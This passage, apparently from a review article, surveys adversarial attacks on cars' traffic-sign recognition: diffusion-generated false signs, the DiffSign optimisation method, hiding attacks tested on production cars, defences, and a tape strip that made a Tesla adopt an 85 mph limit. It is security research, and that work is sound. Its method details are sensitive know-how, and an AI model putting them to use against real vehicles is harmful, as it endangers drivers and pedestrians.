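On average it was. When all four features changed, the ordinary classifier's rate of "stop sign" labels fell from 93% to 78%, and the robustified one's fell from 93% to 61%. Most of that gap comes from DALL-E 2, though, whose images had hardly fooled the detectors in the first place:

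| Image model | Ordinary classifier, normal sign → all four changed | Robustified classifier, normal sign → all four changed |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 100% → 70% | 100% → 34% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 80% → 66% | 78% → 58% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 100% → 98% | 100% → 92% |

DeepFloyd IF made the most effective images, and the robustified classifier still labelled 92% of them as stop signs. Either the processing left many non-robust features in place, or the classifier was responding to something a person could see too. These classifiers also had to assign one of COCO's labels to every image, even if none fit.

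Fire hydrants gave a similar average result. The test failed for horses because the robustified classifier could not recognise even normal generated horses. Sato and colleagues accept that their evidence does not establish the cause, and note that the method came from work on much smaller images.

One rival explanation is that the diffusion models and the detectors may have trained on some of the same photographs and could therefore share the quirks of those photographs. To test this, the team split three small image collections in half and trained diffusion models and classifiers on the same half or on different halves. The classifiers' accuracy on the generated images differed by at most four percentage points between the two setups, which makes this explanation less likely.

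### Eleven prints and a Tesla

The team then printed 11 of the images on ordinary paper, taped the sheets together and held them up to the windscreen cameras of a Tesla Model 3. For 8 of the 11, the car's display showed a stop sign. The team had not optimised the images against the Tesla, and the attack needed only a public image generator and an office printer.

The 73% success rate is for hand-picked images, because the team chose those that had scored highest on detectors, especially YOLO v5. The set also looks more mixed in the supplement's captions than in the headline. Two of the eight successes came from Google Duet with the plain prompt "stop sign", a third was a red pentagon, and the other five were blue, pink or green. The one print from DeepFloyd IF, the strongest model in the digital tests, failed.

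Sato and colleagues argue that blue, green and oddly shaped signs could not fool the car this often by coincidence. That is plausible, and a carmaker's system should recognise more kinds of road sign than COCO includes. The argument would be more convincing if they had also tested the car on coloured boards that were not made by a diffusion model.

The car was not driving towards the signs, and the images worked less well at other distances, so the team doubts that the attack is an immediate threat to a fast-moving car, though they do not rule out an effect on one. They told Tesla about the problem before they published.

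### DiffSign: adding a detector's feedback

In the NDD attack, the attacker can only generate more images and keep the ones that work. A better method is to let a target model guide the generator, as *SD-NAE* did for everyday objects. Its program adjusted the numbers that represent one word of the prompt, such as "broccoli", to make the resulting picture fool a classifier. This worked in 43.5% of 200 attempts, all starting from images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Adjusting the random noise that the picture starts from worked in only 10%.

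Ma and colleagues applied the idea to road signs with a method called DiffSign. Two of them, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, had also worked on the NDD attack. The team wanted a picture that people would take for graffiti or an advertisement but a car's recognition system would classify as a particular sign. Such a picture could be put on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, so an attacker would not need to alter a real sign.

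The prompt describes the target sign but replaces what people look for with something else, such as a painted ghost instead of the word "STOP". Stable Diffusion 2.1 makes a picture from the prompt and some random noise. The program pastes that picture into a street scene at a random position, with random changes that imitate different views, and runs a detector on the scene. It then measures how far the result is from what the attacker wants:

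$$L = L_s + \lambda L_d$$

The detection loss, *L*_d, is small when the detector reports the target sign, and the similarity loss, *L*_s, is small when the picture looks like the ghost. *λ* sets the weight of the detection loss relative to the similarity loss.

The detection loss uses only the candidate boxes that overlap most with the pasted picture:

$$L_d = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\big(\max(0,\;\tau - p_c)\big)^2$$

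*C* is that set of boxes, *p*_c is the detector's score for the target sign in box *c*, and *τ* is the score at which the detector reports a sign. With a threshold of 0.5, a box that scores 0.3 adds 0.04 to the sum, and a box that scores 0.6 adds nothing. Only boxes that score below the threshold therefore influence the search.

The similarity loss relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers. CLIP's training gives a picture and its caption lists that point in nearly the same direction, so the angle between two lists measures how well a phrase fits a picture:

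$$L_s = 1 - \cos\big(E_{\text{image}}(X),\,E_{\text{text}}(m)\big)$$

*X* is the picture, the two *E*s are CLIP's image and text encoders, and *m* is what Ma and colleagues call the masked prompt, which keeps the odd part of the prompt, such as the ghost, and leaves out the description of a normal stop sign. Without this term, the search tends to bring back the word "STOP", which helps fool the detector but makes the trick obvious to people.

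The program next calculates how to reduce the total loss, as in other white-box attacks. It then adjusts two of the diffusion model's inputs rather than the picture's pixels: the starting noise and the numbers that represent an empty prompt, which the model uses as a reference point when it follows the real one. The diffusion model makes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. Because the diffusion model generates every version, the result looks like a picture of a ghost rather than coloured static.

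Calculating the exact gradient through every denoising step would be expensive. Ma and colleagues use a shortcut based on the standard formula for a half-noised picture, in which *X*₀ is the finished picture, *ε* is noise and *α*_t sets the mix at step *t*:

$$X_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,X_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

If *ε* stays fixed, a small change to *X*_t changes the finished picture by 1/√*α*_t times as much, and the program can skip the steps in between. One attack takes 27 minutes on a single data-centre graphics processor. SIB and FTE, the attacks by Zhao, Jia and their colleagues, take 47 and 63 minutes.

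### Which parts of the method matter

The team removed parts of DiffSign one at a time and tested the results in simulated scenes. With a stop sign as the target, the complete method fooled the detector in 82.2% of scenes. Without the detection loss, that fell to 0.9%. This suggests that diffusion images don't fool detectors by nature, although it was not quite a fair test because the similarity loss was still making the picture look more like a ghost. Without the similarity loss, the rate rose by about six points to 88.6%, but the word "STOP" often reappeared.

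Stable Diffusion seems to have been trained on few images of Chinese speed-limit signs, and without help from the attacker the method worked in only 14.6% of scenes. When the attacker started from a picture of a real 5 km/h sign, worked backwards to the noise that would have produced it, and then asked for something else, such as a robot, in place of the number, the rate rose to 82.5%. A false sign made this way starts as a real one with its number replaced, so it may keep more of the original sign than the ghost picture does.

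### Printed posters in sun, cloud and darkness

For the outdoor tests, Ma and colleagues printed each picture as a poster 60 centimetres square and filmed it from several angles and up to 30 metres away. Their camera matched those used in Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system. The table shows the share of video frames in which YOLO v5, the detector they had used to design the posters, reported the target sign.

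| Target sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The team's average of 83.3% combines two different results. The speed limit sign worked in nearly every frame in any light. The stop sign averaged 69% and failed in more than half of the frames at night, mostly at longer distances. The team argues that even this rate would amount to complete success in a real car, because many cars use spatial memorisation, which means they remember a sign after detecting it briefly. They inferred this from earlier work and did not test a stop sign on a real car.

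The posters transferred to other detectors much better than most earlier attacks did. The team ran the stop-sign videos filmed on a sunny day, with the camera facing the poster, through six other detectors. Faster R-CNN reported a stop sign in every frame. DETR, Mask R-CNN and YOLO v3 did so in 94% to 99% of frames, and YOLO v11, from 2024, in 81%. YOLO v4 was the hardest to fool, reporting a stop sign in 64% of frames overall and 17% of those beyond 25 metres. The false speed limit fooled Faster R-CNN in 84% of frames.

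The reservation about the attack by Jia and colleagues also applies here. The two speed-limit detectors were trained on the same collection of Chinese road signs, and the stop-sign detectors are standard models of a kind usually trained on COCO.

### The earlier attacks, retested

Ma and colleagues compared DiffSign with its predecessors on eight detectors, using 1,000 simulated scenes. They shrank and rotated each false sign at random and pasted it onto a photograph with no stop sign. The table gives the average share of scenes in which a detector reported a stop sign, and the range across detectors.

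| Attack | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| NDD, without the word "STOP" | 15.3% | 1.6% to 44.4% |
| NDD, with the word "STOP" | 45.8% | 28.1% to 78.2% |
| SIB poster | 17.0% | 0.5% to 98.6% |
| DiffSign | 82.7% | 42.0% to 100% |

The NDD attack had a far lower success rate here than the 88% that Sato and colleagues had reported for signs with altered text. Sato and colleagues gave the detectors the generated pictures themselves, while this test shrank each sign to 60 to 150 pixels across and put it in an unrelated scene, which is closer to what a car's camera sees. A rival team's version of an attack can also be weaker than the original, but here two people had worked on both versions.

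Leaving the word "STOP" in the NDD pictures tripled the detection rate. Text may therefore affect detection more than the first study suggested, or pictures with legible text may also resemble stop signs in other ways.

The SIB poster succeeded nearly every time against YOLO v3, the model it was designed on, but no more than 20.4% of the time against any other. DiffSign's one weak result was against DETR, which reported its stop sign in 42% of the simulated scenes but in 99% of the outdoor frames. A head-on view in sunshine can therefore make an attack look considerably more effective than it is.

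### Two production cars and a simulated one

Ma and colleagues tested false signs on two production cars from leading brands, which they do not name. One car cannot recognise stop signs, so they used the false 5 km/h limit and, on the other car, a false "children crossing" sign. They drove past the posters on a sunny afternoon, with each poster either ahead of the car or off to one side. Someone in the back seat watched the displays, and a run counted as a success if the sign appeared there. After each run they moved the car away and made sure the sign was no longer in its memory.

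The attack worked in 97% of runs, with ten runs for each scenario. The description of the test does not give the number of scenarios. Two cars with two poster positions each would make four scenarios and 40 runs, with about one failure.

This is much stronger evidence than the Tesla test. The cars were moving, the team repeated each run, and the posters had been designed on a different model. However, it covers only two cars in good light and two kinds of sign, neither of them a stop sign. It also measures only what the display showed, not whether either car would have slowed down for the false limit.

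The team tested that question only in simulation, using PASS, a platform for testing the security of self-driving software. A simulated car approached a false stop sign ten times from random starting positions. It stopped all ten times for DiffSign but never for SIB or either version of the NDD attack. Ma and colleagues explain that the car detected DiffSign from much farther away and had time to react, while it detected the SIB poster too late.

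They describe these as unnecessary emergency stops, but they counted stops without reporting how hard the car braked or what would have happened to a car behind it.

### Would a passer-by notice?

Ma and colleagues asked 121 people the question that had caused trouble in the earlier survey. This time, 90% saw a real stop sign in an ordinary picture of one, which makes the other answers easier to trust. For DiffSign, 21% saw a stop sign, the same share as for the SIB poster.

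DiffSign's images look clearly less peculiar than those from older attacks. When the team asked people whether each image was likely to appear in daily life, 41% said yes for DiffSign, compared with 12% for SIB, 14% for FTE and 18% for NDD pictures without "STOP". Most people still thought the DiffSign pictures looked out of place. NDD pictures with "STOP" scored higher, at 63%, because 68% of people took them for stop signs, which makes them less useful as an attack.

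A further test repeated the feature-by-feature comparison with DiffSign pictures and 100 people. With the text removed, only 19% of people recognised a stop sign, while the detector still reported one in 82% of simulated scenes. With the shape removed, 35% of people recognised the sign and the detector reported it in 62% of scenes. Both studies found that people rely more on the word, while detectors rely more on the shape. This difference is the best-supported explanation for why these attacks work, and it does not require any invisible patterns.

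### Defences against generated signs

One possible defence is for the car to check the sign for the word "stop". Sato and colleagues tested this on images with ordinary text-recognition software. It caught 92% of the attacks that used DeepFloyd IF images with altered text, and wrongly rejected 4% of genuine signs. When the prompt had changed some other feature, the word was often still there, and the software caught as few as 40% of the attacks.

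Ma and colleagues tested a wider range of defences against DiffSign. Those that need the least computation slightly degrade the camera image before it reaches the detector, for instance by compressing or blurring it, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. At strong settings, most of these reduced the attack's success, but none stopped it.

Other defences look for suspicious patches and remove them. They did poorly because DiffSign pictures resemble ordinary ones, so a filter that removes the false signs tends to remove real signs as well:

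- NAPGuard let the detector keep finding 97% of real signs, but the attack still worked 83% of the time.
- SAC, which blacks out suspicious areas, reduced the attack to 58%.
- NutNet reduced it to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of real signs. A car with this defence would still fall for many false signs and would miss nearly all the genuine ones.

A fourth kind of detector, ContraNet, checks whether a model's label fits the visible content of the image. It caught the DiffSign pictures without text but missed those with text, even though people might not be able to read the text. Ma and colleagues conclude that detectors should give text more weight. An attacker would then have to put a readable "STOP" on the picture, and people would recognize the sign.

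### Work from 2026

Newer attacks put adversarial patterns on things other than posters. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) put them on pedestrians. Several people standing together give the car a larger pattern to misread, and they can stop the attack by walking apart. The experiments covered only stop signs, and the paper leaves testing in different weather, different lighting and busier streets to future research.

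According to Waseda University's announcement *A paper got accepted!* (2026), Zhuge, Tsuruoka and colleagues trained a generative model on street graffiti and used it to make patches that disrupt the detection of traffic signs. They optimised the graffiti with full knowledge of a model, then searched for the best place to put it without that knowledge. The attack succeeded in up to 72.8% of cases. This figure is not directly comparable with DiffSign's 83.3%, because it is a best result rather than an average and the attack aimed to disrupt the reading of real signs.

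DiffSign still needs one detector whose internals the attacker knows. *Decision Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the label the target gives each picture. It repeatedly adds some noise to a picture and uses a diffusion model to clean it up, checking the label of each version. A car's dashboard shows roughly the same information to anyone sitting inside. But the tests used 1,000 everyday images and no road signs, and on a real car the attacker would have to show the camera a new picture for every query.

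## Published attacks tested on four production cars

Ma and colleagues' false signs fooled two production cars in 97% of runs. Attacks that try to hide real signs have been far less successful. Wang and colleagues tested three published hiding attacks on four car models, and only 2 of 30 combinations of car and altered sign worked. They also found that most of the cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it only briefly, which makes real signs harder to hide and helps false signs work.

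### The signs, the cars and the runs

Earlier tests on production cars had each used a single car model. Wang and colleagues tested four models from the best-selling brands in the United States, and estimate that these cars' systems make up at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold there in 2023. To protect the carmakers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and list five models, only four of which they tested.

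Wang and colleagues tested RP2, SIB and FTE, which they said were the only hiding attacks that had worked in the physical world on a detector other than the one they were designed for. Every test on a production car is a transfer attack of this kind. The team used each method with two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and two kinds of sign, a stop sign and a 25 mph limit. This gave 12 altered signs, and the team added an ordinary sign of each kind as a control.

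These were new signs made with published methods. The original teams had not released their code, so the results depend partly on how well Wang's group rebuilt it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, provides some evidence on this. The group's own RP2 stickers hid a stop sign from YOLO v2 in 61.0% of outdoor frames, compared with the 63.5% that Eykholt and colleagues originally reported.

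The team set up the signs on the roof of a parking structure, out of sight of public roads, and drove past them at 5 mph. They worked on sunny afternoons and used a light meter to keep conditions similar. Each car passed each sign three times. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign correctly. Not every car could read both kinds of sign, so there were 30 combinations instead of 48.

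| Car | Signs it could read | Altered signs tested | Altered signs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 |
| C2 | Stop and speed limit | 12 | 2, both stop signs |
| C3 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| C4 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 |

The two signs that fooled C2 did so in all three runs, and the other 28 combinations failed in all three. The low overall success rate is not very comforting for C2 drivers, since an attacker can choose which car to target and C2 reliably missed two of the six altered stop signs.

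None of the altered speed limit signs fooled any car, including signs made with FTE, the method Jia and colleagues had used to hide a 40 km/h limit from a 2021 model. Wang and colleagues asked Jia's team about its test and learned that it had tried each sign only once.

### Comparing 6.67% with 51.6%

Two successes out of 30 is 6.67%. Wang and colleagues compare this with 51.6%, the average of the transfer rates in the three original papers (18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE).

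The comparison is rough because the 51.6% is the average share of video frames in which a detector missed the sign, while the 6.67% is the share of combinations in which a car never displayed it. The original rates also measure different things. RP2's comes from 47 of 249 outdoor frames on a single detector, and FTE's is an average over four detectors, all trained on the same images as the surrogate.

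Even if the attacks worked as well on production cars as the papers reported, the two percentages could still differ. A sign that a detector misses in half of all frames is still detected in the other half. Whether the car then displays the sign depends on what its software does with those frames, and Wang and colleagues found a way to investigate this from outside.

### The memory experiment

The team parked each car and showed it an ordinary sign at the roadside for one second. Then they hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had been. They repeated the test on every car with the sign in view for three seconds.

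Every car except C1 retained the sign in every trial, even after detecting it for one second and waiting a minute. C1 never retained it. After C2 detected a stop sign, the symbol stayed on its display until the car passed the spot where the sign had been. After a car detected a speed limit sign, the new limit appeared on the display as the car passed that spot. The cars had evidently stored the sign's position as well as its type.

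Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. Ordinary object tracking also carries a detection from one frame to the next, but usually for no more than about three seconds. The cars with spatial memorisation kept the sign in memory until they had passed it, however long that took. This design makes sense because a roadside sign leaves the camera's view before the car reaches it, and a speed limit only starts to apply at the sign. The car that Jia and colleagues tested also displayed a limit only after passing the sign, which would fit the same design, but they did not test its memory.

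### Why hiding is harder than appearing

Suppose a car has five chances to detect and memorise a sign as it approaches. An attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed all five times, because after a single detection the car memorises the sign and displays it at the right place. An attacker who wants the car to display a false sign has to succeed only once, because the car memorises that sign too.

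If *f*₁ to *f*ₘ are the chances that the attack works at each of *m* moments, and the moments are independent, then:

$$P(\text{hiding}) = f_1 f_2 \cdots f_m$$

$$P(\text{appearing}) = 1-(1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_m)$$

If each attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments, the hiding attack, which must work at all five, succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. The appearing attack needs to work only once, so it succeeds 96.9% of the time. A study that reported the average share of frames in which each attack worked would score both at 50%.

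With five moments, the gap between the success rates of hiding and appearing attacks is at most 93.8 percentage points. Wang and colleagues describe this figure in places as if it were a minimum, but the gap shrinks as the success rate at each moment moves above or below 50%. At 90% per moment, a hiding attack succeeds 59% of the time and an appearing attack almost always succeeds. To hide a sign from such a car in half of all approaches, an attacker needs to succeed about 87% of the time at each moment.

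Independence is a strong assumption because neighbouring moments share the same light, background and viewing angle. If the attack always worked at all five moments or at none, hiding and appearing would both succeed 50% of the time. Real approaches probably fall between these two cases. With equal success rates at each moment, hiding would still never be easier than appearing, because an attack can't be more likely to succeed at every moment than at one or more.

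The results of misreading attacks, which make a car read one sign as another, are harder to predict. If the first reading stays in memory, the attack has to work when the car first detects the sign from far away. If later readings replace earlier ones, the last reading of a speed limit decides the outcome. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the cars follow.

### A new measure of success

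Researchers usually divide the approach to a sign into stretches of a few metres and measure a success rate in each. Wang and colleagues designed two measures that use these same rates but take memory into account, one for hiding attacks (SysHA) and one for appearing attacks (SysAA):

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)} \qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-f_i)^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the share of frames in stretch *i* in which the attack works, *n* is the number of stretches, *d* is the distance from which the detector can normally see the sign, *v* is the car's speed, and *t* is the shortest time the car needs to memorise a sign. The car covers the distance in *d*/*v* seconds, which gives it *d*/(*vt*) opportunities to memorise the sign. Each stretch contains an equal number of these opportunities, and that number is the exponent. With a 50% rate in every stretch and five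 opportunities in total, the formulas again give 3.1% and 96.9%.

The team printed signs made with the three hiding methods and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. They calculated both the usual measure, which is the share of frames in which the attack worked, and the new one. They tested each attack first on the detector it was designed for, then on six others. The table also gives the transfer rates from the original papers.

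| Hiding attack | Known detector, frames | Known detector, SysHA | Six other detectors, frames | Six other detectors, SysHA | Original transfer rate, frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 18.9% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 46.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 89.8% |

FTE shows how a hiding attack can fail because it is weak at one range of distances. On the detector it was designed for, it hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres and 74.5% of those beyond 25 metres, but in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. A car with spatial memorisation would almost certainly detect the sign in that range.

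FTE also transferred much less well than its original paper suggested. Its rate fell from 89.8% to 35.7% on a new set of detectors. This supports the earlier concern about testing on detectors trained on the same pictures as the surrogate. But RP2 did better than in its own paper.

For SIB, the team also compared hiding with appearing, and the new measures reversed the ranking:

| SIB attack | Detectors | Share of frames | With memory |
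|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Known | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Appearing | Known | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Hiding | Six others | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Appearing | Six others | 31.7% | 64.2% |

Some refinements also look less useful under the new measures. When Wang and colleagues added Zhao and colleagues' nested patterns to an appearing attack made with RP2, the share of frames in which the attack worked rose from 67.6% to 82.8%. The system-level success rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the sign without nested patterns already fooled the detector in every frame between 5 and 10 metres.

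### How far to trust the new figures

The biggest uncertainty is *t*. The memory experiment showed that one second is enough for three of the cars, but they may need less. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged their results over 20 values of *t*, from 0.05 seconds to 1 second, and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The result depends heavily on how long the car is assumed to need to memorise a sign. At 30 mph, with SIB's rates for the known detector, the formula gives about 70% if the car needs a full second and less than 0.1% if it needs 0.05 seconds. The reported 45.1% is an average across this range, and the figure for any particular car may be far from it.

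Some of the frame rates are also unreliable. RP2 appears to hide a stop sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres. The same percentages appear in the group's 2023 study, which also tested an ordinary stop sign, and YOLO v2 never detected that sign beyond 20 metres, so the misses at those distances can't be attributed to the stickers. Without those distances, RP2's average falls from 56.8% to about 35%. Its SysHA stays the same, because multiplying by 100% has no effect.

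SIB's results differ even more between the two studies. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used sign images supplied by Zhao's team, and YOLO v3 detected the altered sign in every frame between 5 and 15 metres. In the later study, YOLO v3 missed the SIB sign in 56.6% of frames between 5 and 10 metres and 82.0% between 10 and 15. With the 2023 rates, the formula would give SIB a score of zero instead of 45.1%. Differences in the signs or the filming could explain this. A single printed sign is also weak evidence of how well a method works.

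### Does memory explain the failures?

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorisation may be a major reason the attacks did so poorly on real cars. They point out that their measure predicts an average success rate of 12.6% on unfamiliar detectors. This is much closer to the 6.67% they observed than the figure given by the usual measure, the share of frames.

Spatial memorisation doesn't explain the individual cars' results well. C1 didn't have it, so it should have been the easiest to fool, yet all six altered stop signs failed against it. Two signs fooled C2, which did have it, and no attack fooled any other car. Spatial memorisation could still have contributed to the other 22 failures, but four cars are too few to separate its effect from that of their other differences.

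Part of the argument might still hold because of how the tests were scored. If C1 briefly displayed a stop sign and the observers counted that as a failed attack, then the attack had to work throughout the approach on C1 too. But in that case the scoring rule, rather than the car's memory, made hiding the sign difficult.

Poor transfer is a simpler explanation, and it applies to all four cars. In the team's measurements, the three methods hid a sign from unfamiliar detectors in only 39.1% of frames on average. Eykholt and colleagues had assumed that a car would act on what it detects in most frames. Under that rule, most of these attacks would fail even on a car with no memory. Carmakers' systems may also differ from public detectors more than public detectors differ from each other, because carmakers use private training data and their own cameras. Jia and colleagues had already called the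 unknown design of a real car's model the biggest obstacle to such attacks.

The team saw two successes in 30 combinations (6.67%), while a rate of 12.6% would predict about four. With so few successes, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 22%, even if all 30 combinations were independent, so the closeness of the two percentages does little to settle the matter.

Some cars could in principle take speed limits from a digital map, which would make stickers on a sign irrelevant. Wang and colleagues ruled out this explanation. No map would have included their temporary signs on the roof of a parking structure, so the cars must have read them by camera.

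### Three runs at walking pace

With only three runs per combination, the test could have missed an occasional success on a particular car. A sign that worked half the time would still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. But the test is unlikely to have missed many successes, because all 84 runs of the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed. If each of those signs had worked in one run out of ten, the chance of seeing no successes would be about 1 in 7,000.

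The team says it stopped at three runs per sign because a full set already took more than two hours per car. Someone had to put up each sign by hand, and the driver had to drive back to the start after every run. With 30 runs per sign, the tests would have lasted at least ten hours and the light would have changed completely.

The 30 combinations are also far from independent, a larger problem that more runs would not have solved. They come from four cars, with five sign-reading functions in total, tested at one location in one kind of weather. One of the five functions was vulnerable, which gives only a loose idea of how other cars would respond.

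Testing at 5 mph probably made the attacks less likely to succeed. At that speed, a car takes more than 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, while at 25 mph it takes 2.7 seconds. If the car needs one second to memorise a sign, it has about 13 chances to do so on the slow approach and fewer than three on the fast one. A hiding attack with a 90% chance of working in each second would then succeed in about 24% of slow approaches and 75% of fast ones. This calculation again assumes that the chances are independent, and it applies only to cars with spatial memorisation. Still, some of the signs that failed at 5 mph might have worked at normal speed, and a test at 25 mph would better show how the attacks perform on ordinary roads.

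### Why false signs did better on real cars

Wang's results and the 97% that Ma and colleagues reported are both plausible, even though they seem contradictory. The attacks had different goals, and the signs were of different quality.

Because the cars remember signs they have detected, making a false sign appear is easier than hiding a real one when both attacks have the same success rate per attempt. DiffSign's false stop sign performed worst at night, when a detector reported it in 47.8% of frames. At that rate, a car with spatial memorisation would still have a 96% chance of displaying the sign after five independent opportunities. A hiding attack with the same rate would succeed about 2% of the time, because it would have to work at all five.

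DiffSign also transfers better to unfamiliar detectors. In head-on tests in sunshine, it fooled most of them in more than 80% of frames, compared with an average of 39.1% for the three hiding methods in Wang's tests. At such high rates, an attack depends much less on memory. Neither team tested both kinds of attack on the same cars, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from memory and how much from better signs. Ma and colleagues tested two unnamed car models with different road signs, so their cars may also have been easier to fool.

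An appearing attack can also take effect too late to matter. SIB's false sign should work well on a car that needs only one detection, but it never made the simulated car stop in Ma's tests. A test that counts a symbol on the dashboard as a success would not reveal this problem.

Choosing which signs to test can also raise the success rate, even for attacks on real signs. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, a team at the car electronics company Harman produced about 1,500 altered speed limit signs and displayed them on a television in front of a camera. The team kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier in more than 90% of the views in which that classifier could read the ordinary sign. They chose the most promising of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car on almost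 every lap.

These were mostly misreading attacks, and the scoring was nearly the reverse of Wang's. Harman's team counted a failure when the car ignored an altered sign, which Wang and colleagues would have counted as a success. Harman's team also counted a success when a sign made the recognition system freeze for about a minute. The 40% and 6.67% therefore can't be compared directly, but the method shows what a patient attacker could do. Wang and colleagues tested one sign for each method, surrogate and sign type. Someone with access to the target car could make and test hundreds, then put up only those that work.

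## From a misread sign to a crash

UC Irvine (2025) referred to "aberrant and potentially dangerous driving behavior" when it announced the four-car study, but the tests recorded only what the dashboard displayed. A misread sign can lead to an injury only if several other parts of the car, and usually a human driver, fail to correct the error.

### Between the reading and the collision

A tracker links the detector's findings from frame to frame, so that a brief error does not make an object appear or vanish. It starts following an object once the detector has found it in a set number of consecutive frames, and drops it after a longer run of misses. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), which is by a different team from FTE, cites a recommended setting of 6 frames to start and 60 to drop for a camera recording 30 frames a second.

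Once the tracker has picked up a sign, a hiding attack therefore has to succeed in 60 consecutive frames. If the frames are independent, an attack that works in 98% of them has a 30% chance of doing that (0.98⁶⁰). The 60 frames last two seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 27 metres. Spatial memorisation, which three of the four production cars had, extends this period until the car has passed the sign. An attack that creates a false sign has to succeed in only six frames.

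An attack can also target the tracker. In the same 2019 study, the attack slightly shifted a vehicle's detected position instead of erasing the vehicle, so the tracker predicted a movement that never happened. In 20 clips of recorded traffic, altering three frames in a row nearly always worked, while attacks that only erased the object succeeded at most 25% of the time. These were digital tests, and the dangers the team describes involve other vehicles, not signs.

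A digital map can supply a sign that the camera missed. It helps less against false signs, because a car that always trusted the map would ignore road workers' temporary signs, which no map contains. In 2024, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for a man wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it, according to the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024). The OECD's monitor classed this as a hazard and recorded no harm.

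The planner, the software that chooses the car's speed and path, could still reject a speed limit that makes no sense for the road. If it acts on the misread sign, the outcome depends on how quickly the car can brake, whether a driver steps in, and who else is nearby. Nobody is hurt if the car runs a stop sign at an empty junction or stops suddenly with no car behind it.

How much protection remains depends on the kind of system. A warning display leaves every decision to the driver. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) reported that one such product, the Mobileye 630 PRO, gave a false notice when a drone projected a sign. Ben-Gurion University's *Signs from above*, an account of the drone research, criticises Mobileye but concedes that a device that never drives the car can do little harm. With assisted driving, the car changes its own speed and the driver has to notice the mistake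 in time. A robotaxi has no driver, so it depends on its maps and other sensors to catch the mistake. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can confirm that a pedestrian is there but is little help in reading a sign.

### Two inches of tape and a Tesla

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a rare test in which a misread sign changed how a real car drove. Researchers at the security company first designed stickers that made their own webcam classifier misread speed limit signs. They then tested signs with stickers on the Mobileye camera used in two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. The camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph.

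The team removed stickers to find out how few it needed, and got from four down to a single strip of black tape, about two inches (5 cm) long, that lengthened the middle bar of the "3". The display still showed 85. The attack no longer needed a calculated pattern, so anyone with tape could have copied it.

These Teslas could also set their cruise control to the detected limit when the driver double-tapped the lever. The trick apparently worked only the first time the driver switched the function on. Whenever the camera had misread the sign, the cruise control adopted the false limit. The car began to accelerate towards 85, and the researcher braked well before it reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) reported that both models sped up by 50 mph, which is more than McAfee says happened.

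The car had few safeguards against the error. The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) remarked that one would hope a car could recognise 85 mph limits as unusual. The remaining safeguard was the driver, who could see the false limit on the display and feel the car accelerate. A driver who did nothing would have been in real danger, since braking distance grows with the square of speed and a car at 85 mph needs almost six times the distance to brake that it needs at 35 mph.

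McAfee informed Tesla and Mobileye in September and October 2019, and neither announced a fix for the existing cameras. Mobileye replied that the altered sign could fool a person too, and that it had designed the camera to assist a driver, not for autonomous cars. McAfee counters that many people who saw the sign did not notice the alteration. This does not show that they read the sign correctly, because someone who overlooks the tape might read either 35 or 85, and McAfee does not report which number people saw.

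McAfee's head of threat research told Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, that real attackers were unlikely to bother until cars were truly autonomous. The tape did not fool a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, though McAfee calls that testing very limited. Tesla had already stopped using Mobileye, but owners of the older Teslas cannot upgrade to the newer hardware, according to MIT Technology Review. Tesla's newest cars at the time did not seem to read signs at all, but a Model 3 has since displayed stop signs when researchers held printed diffusion-model images up to its cameras.

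### Speed limit reading becomes compulsory

In 2020, reading speed limits was an optional feature. The law firm Noerr's *Advanced vehicle systems* (2024) explains that since 7 July 2024, a new vehicle can be registered in the European Union only if it has intelligent speed assistance, which helps drivers keep to the limit. Auto Express' *Speed limiters now required on all new cars* adds that the rule has no legal force in the United Kingdom, but that manufacturers have shown no sign of wanting to sell cars without the system there.

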